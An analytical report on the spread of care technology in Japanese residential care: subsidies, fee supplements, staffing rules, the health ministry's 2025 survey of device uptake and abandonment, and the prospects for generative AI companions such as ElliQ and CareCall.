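One trial in the health ministry's 2025 report shows what an ordinary nursing home can expect. A home in Owariasahi, near Nagoya, tried sensors and headsets on several units in late 2024, and the ministry reported no noticeable change in staff time. Staff spent about three minutes less per eight-hour shift on records, but over two minutes more preparing, using and checking the devices.

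After a few weeks, 31 of the 45 staff wanted to keep the equipment, and 36 did by December, evidently because practice helped. Staff in the short-stay unit were less convinced, and 5 of the 11 still wanted to stop using it. Residents there change constantly, but a sensor has to stay in a fixed position, and changing the setting took an outside operator up to three days. One worker complained that the unit was fitting people to rooms instead of rooms to people. Others mentioned false alarms, flat batteries and the feeling that the system was watching them too.

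### Subsidies in 2026

The first subsidies covered half the price of a device, up to 100,000 yen. The national terms for fiscal 2026, described in the ministry's briefing, set much higher limits.

| Purchase | Maximum subsidy |
|---|---|
| A device for lifting or bathing residents | 1 million yen each |
| Any other device on the official list, such as a sensor or talking robot | 300,000 yen each |
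| Record software | 1 million yen for up to 10 staff, rising to 2.5 million for more than 30 |
| A package of software and devices that work together | 4 to 10 million yen |

The subsidy covers at least half the cost, or at least three-quarters if the provider meets extra conditions. A separate budget of 22 billion yen, passed for fiscal 2025, pays four-fifths of the cost and can also cover Wi-Fi and helping staff get used to new software.

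The conditions steer buyers towards the three tools. A residential home gets the higher rate on a package only if it uses sensors, headsets or smartphones, and record software together, and a staff member has taken a training course. Every applicant must submit a plan for improving its work, report the effects for a set period, and accept outside advice or training. Applicants for the higher rate must also make their staffing more efficient and promise to pass any financial gain on to staff as wages.

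Since January 2025, the Association for Technical Aids, a public-interest foundation, has also offered buyers a catalogue of products that outside experts have accepted as care technology. Prefectures use it to decide what to subsidise, and manufacturers pay a fee to appear in it. The catalogue reduces paperwork for prefectures, but a listing does not mean that a device saves time.

### Monthly payments for continued use

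In 2024 the ministry began rewarding continued use with two monthly fee supplements for nursing homes, group homes, short-stay units and other residential services.

The lower supplement is 10 units per resident per month. A unit is worth about 10 yen, so a home with 80 residents receives about 8,000 yen a month. The home must use at least one of the three tools, hold a committee meeting on safety, care quality and staff burden every three months, and keep improving its work. Once a year it must send the ministry data on residents' wellbeing, working hours, overtime and paid leave.

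The higher supplement is 100 units, or about 80,000 yen a month for the same home. It requires all three tools, a division of labour such as giving simple tasks to assistants, and data showing that the changes have worked. The home must also measure its staff's stress and record how they spend their time.

By May 2025, 21.81% of eligible services claimed the lower supplement and 2.48% the higher one. Because of this gap, an association of welfare corporations asked in September 2026 for a supplement in between, the welfare newspaper Fukushi Shimbun reported. Homes evidently found the lower one easier to claim. To get the higher one, they had to buy all the required equipment, reorganise the work and show results, and it was worth less than a third of a regular care worker's monthly pay in 2017.

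The required data may be less informative than the ministry hopes. Homes can report residents' wellbeing on the WHO-5, a questionnaire scored out of 25, and staff may fill it in on residents' behalf. In the Owariasahi trial, staff gave 9 of 30 residents on the units new to sensors a score of 13 or lower before the trial, and 28 of 30 at the end. On units that already had sensors, the number fell from 32 of 34 to 23 of 34. Yet when staff at the same home directly judged whether each resident's quality of life had changed, they answered "no change" for every resident. The changes in scores seem to reflect something other than the residents' lives, perhaps who filled in the form.

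Talking robots don't count for either supplement. A home can still get up to 300,000 yen towards buying one, but it earns nothing extra by continuing to use it.

### A lower staffing ratio for some homes

Since 2024, private care residences that use several kinds of technology may apply to operate with 0.9 workers for every three residents instead of the usual minimum of one. If approved, a residence with 60 residents needs 18 workers instead of 20.

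First it has to try out the new way of working for at least three months with normal staffing. A committee that includes people who provide the care must confirm, with data, that residents are safe, that care is as good as before and that the burden on staff has fallen. The residence sends the data to the authority that licenses it. It must also

- give staff enough rest and fair working conditions;
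- keep a list of people, mainly staff who live nearby, who can come in an emergency;
- check the devices regularly together with the manufacturer;
- train its staff;
- go on visiting those residents who need it in person.

These conditions are stricter than any the ministry attached to purchase grants. On average, sensors saved only about 3% of a night shift in trials, which would not justify cutting staff by a tenth. The ministry expects more from combining devices with assistants. In its official targets, it assumes that homes with the higher supplement or the lower staffing ratio will reduce total working time by 25%, in line with its fiscal 2022 trials.

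The lower ratio may matter little for now. At 2023's average staffing level, a private care residence with 60 residents has 23 workers, well above either minimum. But the ministry wants a larger change by 2040, with residential homes using staff a third more efficiently. An official explained this as moving from 2 residents per worker to about 2.7 in an ordinary nursing home.

At an upper-house hearing in June 2026 on a bill to amend the long-term care insurance law, several experts warned that looser staffing rules would increase the burden on staff, according to Shimbun Akahata. The newspaper belongs to the Japanese Communist Party, which opposes looser rules. Some members of the fee committee, by contrast, had asked for night staffing rules to be relaxed further so that homes would have more reason to buy sensors.

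### The care-plan data system

The effect of payment rules on uptake is clearest in software that residents never see. For each person receiving care at home, a care manager writes a monthly plan and sends it to every provider involved, and the providers send back a record of what they did. Most of these documents went by fax, post or hand until fiscal 2023, when the federation of public health insurers opened an online system for exchanging the data.

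A study from fiscal 2020, before the system existed, estimated that an office would spend 18.1 hours a month on the exchange instead of 52.4 and that its costs would halve. But only 5.3% of providers had joined by May 2025. The federation then waived the charge, and by November the share had risen to 9.3%.

In December 2025 the ministry publicised a package to raise care workers' pay, worth 10,000 yen per worker per month for half a year and 5,000 yen more at providers that worked to improve productivity. Membership of the data system became a condition of support.

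| End of month | Share of providers with a licence |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 10.2% |
| January 2026 | 13.4% |
| February 2026 | 19.6% |
| March 2026 | 27.0% |
| April 2026 | 35.8% |
| May 2026 | 45.1% |

The share rose four percentage points in six months without a charge, then 35 points in five months with wages at stake. Part of the second rise might have come anyway, because a data exchange system becomes more useful as more partners join. But it is hard to see what besides the link to wages could have caused so sudden a change.

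The ministry counts valid licences, so it also counts any office that signed up for the wage money but still uses fax. It seems to have noticed the problem, since providers must also show that they have exchanged data through the system to get the higher fees that started in June 2026.

### The public review of June 2025

On 19 June 2025, six outside reviewers examined the health ministry's programme for speeding up the development of care technology, which pays for effect trials, test laboratories and advice to start-ups. Several of them had visited a care home that used such technology and been impressed. But according to the ministry's minutes, the reviewers questioned how it would know whether the money had helped.

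Ikeda asked why such useful products had not spread. Officials cited the price, which grants were meant to lower, and said many devices were not easy enough for staff to use. They aimed for 50% and later 90% of providers to use technology, but they counted any provider with at least one device, whether a lifting machine or record-keeping software. They accepted that they would eventually need targets for each kind of device and service, but said they did not yet have the data to set them.

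Other reviewers objected to the proposed measures of success. The ministry wanted to judge the start-up advice by the number of products that reached the market. One reviewer said he could not tell whether this was a health ministry programme or an economy ministry one, since a product on sale had not yet made anyone's work easier. Shimada agreed and added that more time with residents would help little if staff were unhappy in their jobs. The ministry replied that different projects needed different measures, but that it would consider changing them.

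Kato questioned the long-term goal of lower staff turnover. He argued that if a machine did part of the work, some workers might leave because the home no longer needed them, and their leaving would count as a failure. He suggested counting residents per worker. Officials answered that most of the country had too few care workers, so keeping them was the right aim, and that they already tracked staffing ratios elsewhere.

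The reviewers agreed that the programme was necessary. In a joint comment, they asked the ministry to consider adding relief for workers and better workplaces to the measures for the start-up scheme. They also noted that the indicators did not show uptake by type of device, although uptake differed greatly between types. They asked the ministry to track uptake of each type over time and, where it did not rise, to find out why before deciding what to do.

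### Prefectures and the finance ministry's advisers

In September 2025, the health ministry again surveyed uptake by device type. The prefectures, which run the grants, also mostly measure uptake. The ministry's *都道府県における生産性向上の取組に関する調査及び普及支援（中央管理事業）並びに2025年日本国際博覧会設営等事業 事業報告書* (2026) lists the indicators that 23 prefectures had chosen. Eighteen tracked the share of providers that had introduced technology, and none tracked the share that used it. Their definitions also differ, so their figures are hard to compare.

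Prefectural officials reported at regional meetings in autumn 2025 that introducing devices did not ensure that homes kept using them, and that one year of support was too short to complete a cycle of changes. Some prefectures now send advisers back for a second year. Forty-five of the 47 prefectures had a desk where providers could get advice, but about half of those that answered said that few providers contacted them. Some also received fewer enquiries outside the subsidy application season, so providers seem to want the grant more than the advice.

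On 20 November 2026 the Fiscal System Council, which advises the finance minister, told her that surveys had found no statistically significant link between introducing care technology and higher productivity or wages, Fukushi Shimbun reported. The council blamed the fee system, under which a home that installs devices and then reduces its staff can lose supplements that reward generous staffing, so it keeps everyone. It asked the health ministry to cut those supplements, loosen their conditions and, in the longer term, pay for results such as residents needing less care.

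The council has a point about incentives, which fits the economists' finding that homes with robots did not have fewer staff. But savings of a few minutes per shift would be too small to show up in productivity or wages under any fee rules. The council's job is to limit spending, so it has a reason to prefer the explanation that leads to lower fees.

It also judged that care providers were financially healthy compared with earlier years and other industries. According to Fukushi Shimbun, the health ministry's draft aims for the 2027 fee revision, published on 30 September, start from a 2025 survey in which about 40% of providers made a loss. The ministry wants to raise pay, simplify the fees and improve care through higher productivity. Half of the nursing homes in the association of welfare corporations were losing money, and the association wants higher basic fees and continued help with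 buying technology.

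## Which devices were still in use in 2025

The health ministry's autumn 2025 survey measured uptake separately for each type of device, as the outside reviewers had asked that June. It also measured the share of buyers that had stopped using their devices. Few providers had a communication device, and almost a fifth of those that had introduced one had stopped using it. Monitoring sensors and record software were common, and hardly any provider had given them up.

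### How the ministry sampled providers

Between September and November 2025, the Mitsubishi Research Institute sent the health ministry's questionnaire to 19,606 providers of 22 kinds of service, and 6,875 of them (35.1%) replied. The institute chose 13,113 of the providers at random within each kind of service and added 6,493 that claimed fee supplements linked to technology, because the ministry also wanted to know how those supplements were working.

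The ministry calculated uptake from the random sample alone, which produced 4,502 replies, 2,565 of them from residential services. It calculated continued use from every provider that had introduced the device, including those from the second sample and from home-visit and day services. The two percentages in each row of the table below therefore describe different groups of providers.

| Device | Residential providers that had introduced it | All providers that had introduced it | Of these, no longer using it |
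|---|---|---|---|
| Record software | 56.4% | 3,803 | 0.3% |
| Monitoring sensors | 47.2% | 2,769 | 1.8% |
| Bathing aids | 26.2% | 1,499 | 2.7% |
| Headsets and similar | 22.3% | 1,665 | 4.7% |
| Transfer aids | 15.8% | 903 | 18.7% |
| Meal and nutrition systems | 9.6% | 491 | 1.6% |
| Rehabilitation systems | 6.1% | 404 | 3.5% |
| Mobility aids | 4.4% | 262 | 11.8% |
| Communication devices | 2.9% | 191 | 18.8% |
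| Toileting aids | 2.2% | 156 | 12.8% |
| Wearable health monitors | 2.1% | 165 | 7.9% |
| Dementia support devices | 1.3% | 87 | 4.6% |

The ministry correctly reported in its summary that, for every type of device, about 80% or more of the providers that had introduced one were still using it, but the share differed widely between types. Providers had most often given up devices that someone has to bring to a resident, set up or stay with, tasks that staff had complained about in the fieldwork. They had mostly kept devices that stay in place, such as bathing aids, or that run through the whole shift, such as sensors.

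The table also shows that some early priorities have spread little. Power-assist suits for care workers have been on the official list since 2012, yet only 45 of the 6,875 providers reported having a motorised one. Another 141 had suits without a motor.

### Of 1,000 residential providers

Combining the two percentages gives a rough estimate of how many providers still use each device. Of 1,000 residential providers, about 29 have introduced a communication device. If 80.1% of them still use it, as in the whole survey, that leaves 23. Five or six have stopped, and the rest did not answer the question. Of the same 1,000, 472 have introduced monitoring sensors and 461 still use them, while 158 have introduced transfer aids and 126 still use them.

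Abandonment explains only a small part of the gap in use between communication devices and sensors, because most providers never introduced a communication device. Even if no provider had given one up, 29 would be using one, compared with more than 460 using sensors.

The figures for communication devices are also less certain. The 18.8% comes from 36 of 191 providers, and from sampling error alone the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 25%. The 29 in the example could be anything from 23 to 36. The range for transfer aids is 16% to 21%, so we cannot tell whether providers abandon communication devices more often than transfer aids. The difference between communication devices and sensors is far too large to be due to chance.

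Communication devices had also had less time to fall out of use. Providers first introduced them in late 2021 on average, about a year and a half later than transfer aids. Of the 191 providers, 131 introduced theirs in 2021 or later.

### What could distort the figures

Nearly two-thirds of the providers did not reply. Providers with plenty of equipment probably had more reason to fill in a long questionnaire about technology, so the true uptake may be lower than the survey suggests.

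The institute also sampled some services much more heavily than others. Japan has 14,253 group homes for people with dementia and 8,536 ordinary public nursing homes, but the random sample includes replies from 184 group homes and 493 of these nursing homes. The ministry added up the replies without correcting for this, which raises the average because nursing homes have more technology. The effect seems modest. In the raw replies, 76% of residential providers had at least one device of some kind. Weighting each service by its true number of providers lowers that to 73%.

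The abandonment figures may be too low. Of the 191 providers with a communication device, 96 came from the second sample, which consists of providers already earning money from technology. These providers are probably better than average at keeping devices in use, and the published tables do not separate them from the rest.

Providers with communication devices reported having 10.4 of them on average, and one reported more than 200. Few homes would own even ten talking robots, so some providers probably also counted phones, tablets or headsets. If so, uptake of devices that talk to residents is below 2.9%, and their abandonment rate is probably above 18.8%, because providers rarely give up headsets.

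As in the 2017 survey, the count may omit homes that returned a robot after a trial. It may also omit providers that threw their robots away years ago and have since changed managers.

### What "still using" covers

A provider that uses its robot only once a month could accurately report it as still in use. The ministry also asked how often staff used sensors, bathing aids, rehabilitation systems, and transfer and mobility aids, but it did not ask this about communication devices. Of the providers still using sensors, 90.8% used them almost every day. Of those still using rehabilitation systems, 64.0% used them almost every day and 16.0% used them about once a week or less.

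Providers can use a device daily without changing how they work. Only 24.9% of the providers using sensors had written them into residents' care plans. About three-quarters still made regular night rounds, although many had made them less often or stopped visiting some residents. 3.3% had reduced the number of night staff.

Even the most successful device on the list usually supplements the old routine. Apparently a device can stay in use without the changes to the care program that seemed so important in the national trial, provided it requires little work from staff.

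### Why providers stopped

Providers that had stopped using a communication device, a transfer aid or a toileting aid most often said that it did not have the effect they expected. For sensors, bathing aids and mobility aids, the most common reason was that the resident they had bought the device for was no longer there. An unused sensor can go back into use when another resident needs it, but a device that did not have the expected effect probably will not.

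Only ten providers had given up their record software, and the most common reason was that staff refused to use it.

According to a table in the ministry's report, 403 of 406 providers that had left some or all of their sensors unused in the past week said that staff had refused to use them. But 392 of those 403 left the next question, about why staff had refused, blank, so the 403 figure is almost certainly a data-processing error. The next most common reason, given by 299 providers, was that the intended resident had left, which is consistent with the other answers.

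An interview in the same report describes how one short-stay unit stopped using its sensors. The unit, which has 21 beds and is attached to a nursing home, had bought five sensors that connected to its record software. It bought them mainly for people near the end of life, but it had few such guests. Staff had to open a separate browser window to see the readings. Some did not know which residents had a sensor, and others did not know the unit had any. After a year and a half nobody used them, and the unit has no plans to try again.

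The same unit had used a subsidy to buy a wheeled lift when it replaced its special bath. Staff found it a nuisance to move the lift into place and now hardly use it. Two of them help each resident bathe instead.

Another home, where head office had chosen the equipment, found that staff were using it in ways that added to their work. The home kept the equipment, and its committee periodically revised how staff used it.

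### Expected and perceived benefits

The ministry asked providers why they had introduced each device and which of those aims they felt it had achieved. Providers could choose more than one answer.

| Device | Better care: expected | Better care: perceived | Less staff burden: expected | Less staff burden: perceived | No benefit perceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication devices | 82.7% | 67.0% | 54.5% | 45.0% | 11.5% |
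| Toileting aids | 71.2% | 57.1% | 67.9% | 55.8% | 7.7% |
| Transfer aids | 46.0% | 33.2% | 94.1% | 83.9% | 6.9% |
| Headsets and similar | 62.5% | 52.1% | 71.1% | 65.6% | 2.3% |
| Monitoring sensors | 55.0% | 42.5% | 86.2% | 78.2% | 1.2% |

Two-thirds of the providers with a communication device thought it had improved care, a better result than the abandonment figure might suggest. The survey's definition of better care included helping residents to be independent and take part in social life. Nearly half also thought the device had lightened the work of staff.

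Every device fell short on quality of care, by 10 to 16 percentage points. This matters more for communication devices, because providers bought them mainly to improve care. They bought sensors mainly to relieve staff, and about nine in ten of those that wanted this felt they had achieved it.

The last column contradicts the ministry's text. According to both the full report and the summary, for every device, under 10% of providers perceived no benefit. The table beside that sentence gives 22 of 191 providers, or 11.5%, for communication devices, the only type for which the statement is wrong. With so few providers, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 17%, so it may be below 10%.

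More providers stopped using their communication device (36) than saw no benefit from it (22), so at least 14 of those that stopped named a benefit, gave some other answer or skipped the question. Some evidently stopped using the robot even though they thought it did some good. The home Wright studied had also stopped using Paro, although residents liked it.

These judgements come from whoever filled in the form, who was usually not a resident. Only 50.8% of providers with a communication device said they tracked its effects, which means many of the answers must be impressions.

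### Providers that bought nothing

The ministry asked 1,292 providers without any of the devices why they had none. The most common answers were

- the purchase price (67.9%);
- running costs (48.8%);
- the need for training and for reorganising work (36.1%);
- difficulty choosing a device that suited their problems (32.1%);
- the effort of setting up and maintaining a device (30.0%);
- no problem that called for one (29.3%).

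Only 8.0% admitted to being reluctant to use such technology.

The complaint about price deserves to be taken seriously, since 43.4% of the public nursing homes surveyed by the Welfare and Medical Service Agency, a public lender to care providers, made a loss in fiscal 2024. Installing devices can also bring other costs. One health facility for older people, which was about to buy 20 sensors, told the ministry's interviewers that rebuilding its network would cost more than the sensors.

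But price was probably not the main obstacle for these 1,292 providers, since 870 of them had never applied for a subsidy. When the ministry asked those 870 why, 49.4% said there was no device they wanted, 22.5% said they did not know enough about the subsidies, and only 11.0% said the subsidies were too small. Prefectures had turned down just 32 of the 1,292. Many providers who answered "too expensive" probably meant that the devices were not worth the price to them, even with a subsidy.

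Of the providers that had introduced technology since April 2023, 69.0% had applied for a subsidy. Among those using sensors, 40.4% named available financial help as one reason for getting them. Grants seem to encourage purchases by providers that already see a use for the device.

The prices of communication devices support this reading. The median provider paid about 250,000 yen for each one, compared with 150,000 yen for a sensor and 474,000 for a transfer aid. With the minimum subsidy, a robot would cost the provider about 125,000 yen. Providers with sensors bought about 30 at a time and spent an average of 6.9 million yen on them, so they could have afforded a robot if they had wanted one.

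The ministry also asked providers without each device whether they would like to introduce it. For communication devices, 22.7% said yes, 53.7% said no, and 20.6% could not see a use for one in their service. The share saying yes was 39.2% for sensors and 41.3% for headsets. These answers are a poor guide to purchases, since about eight times as many providers said they wanted a communication device as had ever introduced one.

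In the random sample, almost two-thirds of providers with no device were home-visit, day or care-management services rather than residential homes. The ministry asked 1,664 providers that work in people's homes what made technology hard to use there. Of these, 59.9% said users' homes had no internet connection, 40.3% said it was difficult to get permission to use the home's connection, and 30.8% said they had trouble getting the user or family to agree to the technology. A company that sells a talking device for private homes would have to solve these problems before anyone could judge how well the device converses.

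### Growth since 2017

The ministry compares its 2025 results with a survey from fiscal 2022. Among residential providers, the reported share with monitoring sensors rose from 30.0% to 47.2%, and the share with record software rose from 10.2% to 56.4%. The increase for sensors is believable, but the increase for software is not. Of the providers with software that gave a date, 54% had introduced it by 2020. If the same is true of residential providers, about 30% of them already had software that year, three times the share reported for 2022. Respondents to the earlier survey probably took the category to mean something narrower than ordinary record software. The same calculation for sensors gives about 18% in 2020, which fits the later figures well.

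The best earlier figure for communication devices comes from the 2017 survey used by Eggleston and colleagues, in which 2.8% of nursing homes had one. In 2025 the share was 2.9%, while the share with sensors had risen from 15% to 47% and the share with transfer aids from 8% to 16%. The 2025 figures also cover group homes and other small services, which tend to have less equipment, so uptake of communication devices among nursing homes alone has probably grown somewhat. But it has grown far less than uptake of the other devices, despite years of subsidies.

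Early buyers also seem to be missing from the data. Fewer than a quarter of the providers that gave a date had introduced their communication device before 2021. They make up about 0.7% of residential providers, whereas 2.8% of nursing homes had a robot in 2017. The two groups of providers differ and the numbers are small, but some early buyers have probably got rid of their robots and now report that they never introduced one. The true rate of abandonment would then be higher than 18.8%.

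### What other surveys add

Other surveys confirm that sensors and software are widespread, though none gives a separate figure for robots that talk. The Welfare and Medical Service Agency's *特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査結果* (2026) covers 935 public nursing homes that answered in November and December 2025. Of these, 95.1% had care software, 70.6% monitoring devices and 25.5% headsets. Sensors are more common in this survey than in the ministry's because public nursing homes are among the best-equipped providers. The agency approached its own borrowers and a panel of operators it regularly surveys, and about a quarter replied.

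In October and November 2025, Fukuoka Prefecture in south-western Japan surveyed all 8,193 of its care providers for *介護ロボット・ＩＣＴの導入状況に関するアンケート調査結果*, and 1,386 (16.9%) replied. Of those that replied, 27.6% had fully or partly introduced care robots. Only 6% of providers with ten staff or fewer had a robot, compared with 72% of those with 51 to 100 staff. Some of that gap reflects the type of service, since many small providers only visit people at home.

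The prefecture asked about monitoring and communication devices in a single question, so its results can't show how many providers had a talking robot. Of the 382 providers with any care robot, 273 had a monitoring or communication device, and most of these devices were presumably sensors.

Among the 1,023 Fukuoka providers with robots, software or other information technology, 78.7% said it had reduced the burden of work. Far fewer thought it had shortened working hours (36.6%), improved care (26.3%) or helped to keep staff (6.5%). One provider commented that only some staff benefited so far and that others found the technology an added burden. Another said many staff were still not used to it and it had brought no results yet.

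The most favourable answers come from Shiga Prefecture, near Kyoto, in *介護ロボット導入効果等報告結果 概要* (2024). The prefecture surveyed providers that had received its robot subsidies in fiscal 2021 to 2023, and 116 replied in March and April 2024. About 83% felt that their work had become more efficient, and about 98% wanted to introduce more robots. Shiga published no figure for devices no longer in use. These providers had chosen to apply, had owned their devices for three years at most, and were answering the authority that had helped pay for them. If they wanted another subsidy, they had little reason to report that they had stopped using the previous robot.

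Care providers have adopted AI for office work more readily than communication devices. In the ministry's survey, 578 of the 6,875 providers had introduced generative AI or similar tools, a category that includes software for writing minutes and for standardising methods of care. That is three times as many as had introduced a communication device, although those devices were available at least five years before generative AI.

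## Generative AI companions and the prospects for uptake

The talking robots in Japan's trials and fieldwork mostly played scripted replies. Evidence from 2023 to 2026 suggests that care homes gave them up both because the conversation was poor and because someone had to fetch, charge and pay for them. Companions built on large language models should improve the conversation, so the 2025 survey may be an imperfect guide to their future, but better conversation would do little about the other problems. The same evidence suggests that companions people reach by phone at home have the best chance of doing better than the robots.

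### How a companion works

*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang et al., 2026) describes ARC, a voice companion on a tablet that leads older people through sessions on memory, mood, exercise and social life. Most companions follow similar steps.

1. The software waits until the person has finished speaking. ARC allows three seconds of silence, because older people often pause. A shorter wait would cut them off, and a longer one would make every reply late.
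2. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text, the language model writes a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it out. ARC uses an OpenAI model that takes in and produces speech directly, which shortens the delay.
3. The model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the software has to supply the memory. After each ARC session another model writes a summary, and the software adds the relevant summaries to the instructions for the next session.
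4. The summary also lists possible signs of danger. A commercial service can pass such signs on to relatives or care staff as alerts.

ARC's memory is still imperfect. Viranda and colleagues analysed the transcripts and found that its replies reflected the general subject of a session well but drew only modestly on what the person had told it.

The same technology comes in very different forms. ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is a tabletop device that starts conversations by itself. Hyodol is a South Korean doll that plays the part of a grandchild. CLOVA CareCall, from the South Korean internet company Naver, phones people, and the Japanese city of Nara has tried an advice service in the messaging app LINE. The form affects uptake because it determines what people have to buy, connect and charge.

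### Problems that a language model solves

A language model varies its wording and can talk about almost anything, which should relieve the boredom that Okawa warned about and that staff in Okayama saw.

*Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) draws on the group's work with both generations of software in American homes. In their earlier studies, 26 pairs, each an older person with mild cognitive impairment and a care partner, had a Google smart speaker for ten weeks. It understood only commands that matched a template. When one user mentioned a 49th wedding anniversary and asked for gift ideas, it replied that it didn't know how to help. The group is now testing Robin, a companion that runs on a language model, in an assisted living community. Some conversations with Robin last more than five minutes and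 run to dozens of turns.

Users also expect more of a companion that can discuss anything. A former English teacher told Zubatiy's team that talking to Robin about her book was like talking to "a student who used SparkNotes", a series of study guides.

### Problems that remain

Residents still have to hear a generative AI companion, and one that spoke in a high, fast voice would be as hard to follow as the first version of Hayashi's robots.

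Users had similar complaints about two companion robots, one scripted and one with a language model. Nagata, Satake and colleagues (2025), in *A Conversational Robot for Cognitively Impaired Older People Who Live Alone*, put RoBoHoN, a scripted humanoid 20 centimetres tall, in people's homes in Osaka for 16 weeks. Users liked it and found it easy to use, but they complained of shallow conversation, slow replies, flat batteries and trouble with background noise. Satake (2026), in *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*, reports on a robot with a language model that eight people with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka had at home for a week and 17 older people in London tried in focus groups. Participants again complained of slow replies and shallow conversation, and also of problems with turn-taking. The groups were small, and newer models should be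 faster and better at conversation, but problems with noise and turn-taking also depend on microphones and timing.

Of the two people who left the RoBoHoN study, one was annoyed that the robot kept interrupting her video calls with her family, and the other had no time to play with it. Neither left because of what the robot said. A companion that starts conversations by itself could interrupt more often.

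Someone also has to set up the device and keep it running. Every fault in the RoBoHoN study involved the Wi-Fi or the battery, and the researchers had to visit some homes to fix the problem. In a care home that job falls to staff, who also have to fit the companion into the care program.

### New reasons to stop

Scripted robots could misunderstand people but could not make up facts. Zubatiy and colleagues list invented content among the failures they now see. ARC, by contrast, seldom strayed from its subject but often left out parts of the session it was supposed to deliver.

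Most companions also need an internet connection, because the model runs on a company's servers. Paro works offline, but ElliQ needs stable Wi-Fi, which many older people in Japan do not have at home.

Companions also differ from the old robots in their running costs. Fortune (2023) reported that ElliQ costs individuals 250 dollars plus 30 dollars a month, or 610 dollars in the first year and 360 in each later year. Japanese purchase subsidies cover little of such recurring costs. A manager can leave a robot in a cupboard at no expense, but has to decide whether a companion is worth keeping each time the bill comes. Measured abandonment could therefore rise even if companions are better than the old robots.

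Speech data is also sent off-site. In a Chiba University survey of 1,122 actual or potential users of home-care robots, about 80% would share data such as voice recordings and vital signs with health professionals for research, but only 40 to 50% would share it with robot companies.

### The argument that Japan's record is out of date

The argument rests on four premises:

- Homes and residents gave up talking robots because the conversation was poor.
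- Language models have made the conversation good.
- People keep using a companion that converses well.
- Companions can now reach older people without going through a care provider.

Poor conversation explains only part of the abandonment. In the 2025 survey, providers had given up transfer aids, which do not converse, as often as communication devices. Wright's nursing home returned Paro, whose appeal never depended on speech. However, most providers never bought a talking robot, and the robots' reputation may have put them off. Developers evidently still see a market. According to the health ministry, 36 of the 286 consultations at its care-technology test laboratories in the year to March 2026 concerned communication devices.

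The premise about better conversation is largely true and becoming more so. ARC held 473 sessions with 80 older people, averaging 19 turns and six minutes each, and participants rated it favourably. It ran on a model from December 2024, and companies have since released much stronger ones.

It is much less certain that good conversation keeps people using a companion. The ARC study lasted only three days. In *Leveraging an AI-Driven Voice Companion to Enhance Mental Health in Older Adults* (2025), researchers offered an AI phone companion to 33 people, mostly in American nursing and assisted living facilities. Of the 28 who enrolled, 23 (82%) completed the assessments at the start and after four weeks. Nine of the 11 people with the scripted RoBoHoN, also 82%, finished 16 weeks. Better conversation did not visibly improve retention, though the groups are tiny and finishing a study does not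 mean someone used the device every day.

### Companions on the phone

The strongest argument for discounting the care robots' record is that a companion reached by phone makes little work for care providers. Staff don't have to fetch or clean a device, and residents don't have to share one. Users already own the phone, and no care home has to buy anything or change its routine. Most of the reasons nursing homes stopped using robots therefore don't apply.

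Naver Cloud began piloting CareCall with South Korean local governments in May 2022. The service regularly phones people to ask about their health, meals and sleep, and draws on earlier calls. Izumo, a city in western Japan, has used it since December 2024. In a government contest entry, *AIを活用した高齢者の見守り電話サービス* (Cabinet Secretariat, Japan), Naver's Japanese subsidiary says that calling 10,000 people takes 5 staff instead of 100. That figure doesn't include the work of responding to what people report. In May 2026 Naver promoted the service to other Japanese local governments at a trade fair in Tokyo and held a seminar with Izumo, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Showcases 'Naver Care Call' at Japan's Largest Public Sector Exhibition* (2026).

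Users respond to these calls very differently. Khor and Choi (2026), in *Typologies of older adult engagement with AI check-in calls*, analysed how older people used CareCall and concluded that no single service suits everyone. They recommend checking whether the service suits a person before starting. A centre at Yonsei University has assessed CareCall's social value, and Naver (2026) has published the assessment. According to ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults*, Seoul National University has registered a separate, publicly funded evaluation of an AI call service, due to end in March 2026.

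Nara's trial required even less from any institution. Residents worried about loneliness or dementia could write to a generative AI at any hour, or to a professional during the day. Nara City's *高齢者を対象としたAI相談事業 実証実験報告* (2026) reports 458 registrants and 3,581 messages over about four months. Of the 395 who gave their age, 171 (43.3%) were 70 or over, and the city concluded that older people do not face a high barrier to using AI for advice.

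The conclusion holds for older people who already use LINE. But 458 users is a small number for Nara, a city of about 350,000, and more than half of those who gave their age were under 70, although the service was meant for older people. Messages averaged about eight per person over the whole trial, so many users probably tried it once or twice. People might use a companion more often than an advice service like Nara's.

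Companions delivered by phone do not go through a care provider, but they usually still need an institution. A city has to choose CareCall, pay for it, enrol people and follow up on what they say. If the companion is an app, the older person or a relative has to find it and remember to open it.

### ElliQ in New York State

New York's Office for the Aging gives ElliQ to isolated older people for free. It announced more than 800 devices in May 2022 and had not handed them all out by September 2023, according to WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023). In March 2026, about 750 of some 900 were in use or at least in people's homes, according to Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026), which cites the Associated Press. There was a waiting list, but local case managers had to match each device with someone who had good Wi-Fi and could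 use it in English.

The state and ElliQ's maker report a "95% reduction in loneliness", which is misleading. Fortune reports that 95% of users said they felt less lonely, but this does not mean they felt much less lonely. *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* (Small, 2026) adds that the figure covers people who used ElliQ for at least 30 days. In a hypothetical program, 100 people receive a device, 60 use it for a month and 40 of those answer a questionnaire. If 38 report feeling less lonely, the result is 95% of respondents but only 38% of recipients. Interpreting ElliQ's figure therefore requires knowing how many people originally received the device.

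The 95% figure is also weak evidence about current language models, because the state's director was already citing it in September 2023, when WAMC described ElliQ's conversations as simple.

According to state data reported by Hoodline, active users interact with ElliQ 37 times a day for a total of 23 minutes. Intuition Robotics' *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program* (2024) gives a similar figure of over 30 times. The state figures average about 37 seconds per interaction, which sounds more like prompts and short answers than conversation. High counts can also reflect failures. When Zubatiy and colleagues tested spoken medication reminders on the older kind of speaker, about 38% of users' interactions came from breakdowns, as people repeated themselves or tried to explain.

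### Hyodol in South Korea

Hyodol asks its owner about meals, sleep and medicine, plays songs and quizzes, and chats freely. Hyodol's chief executive told TaiwanPlus in *S. Korea Turns to AI Dolls To Keep Older People Company* that the script casts the doll as a child who cannot survive without its grandmother.

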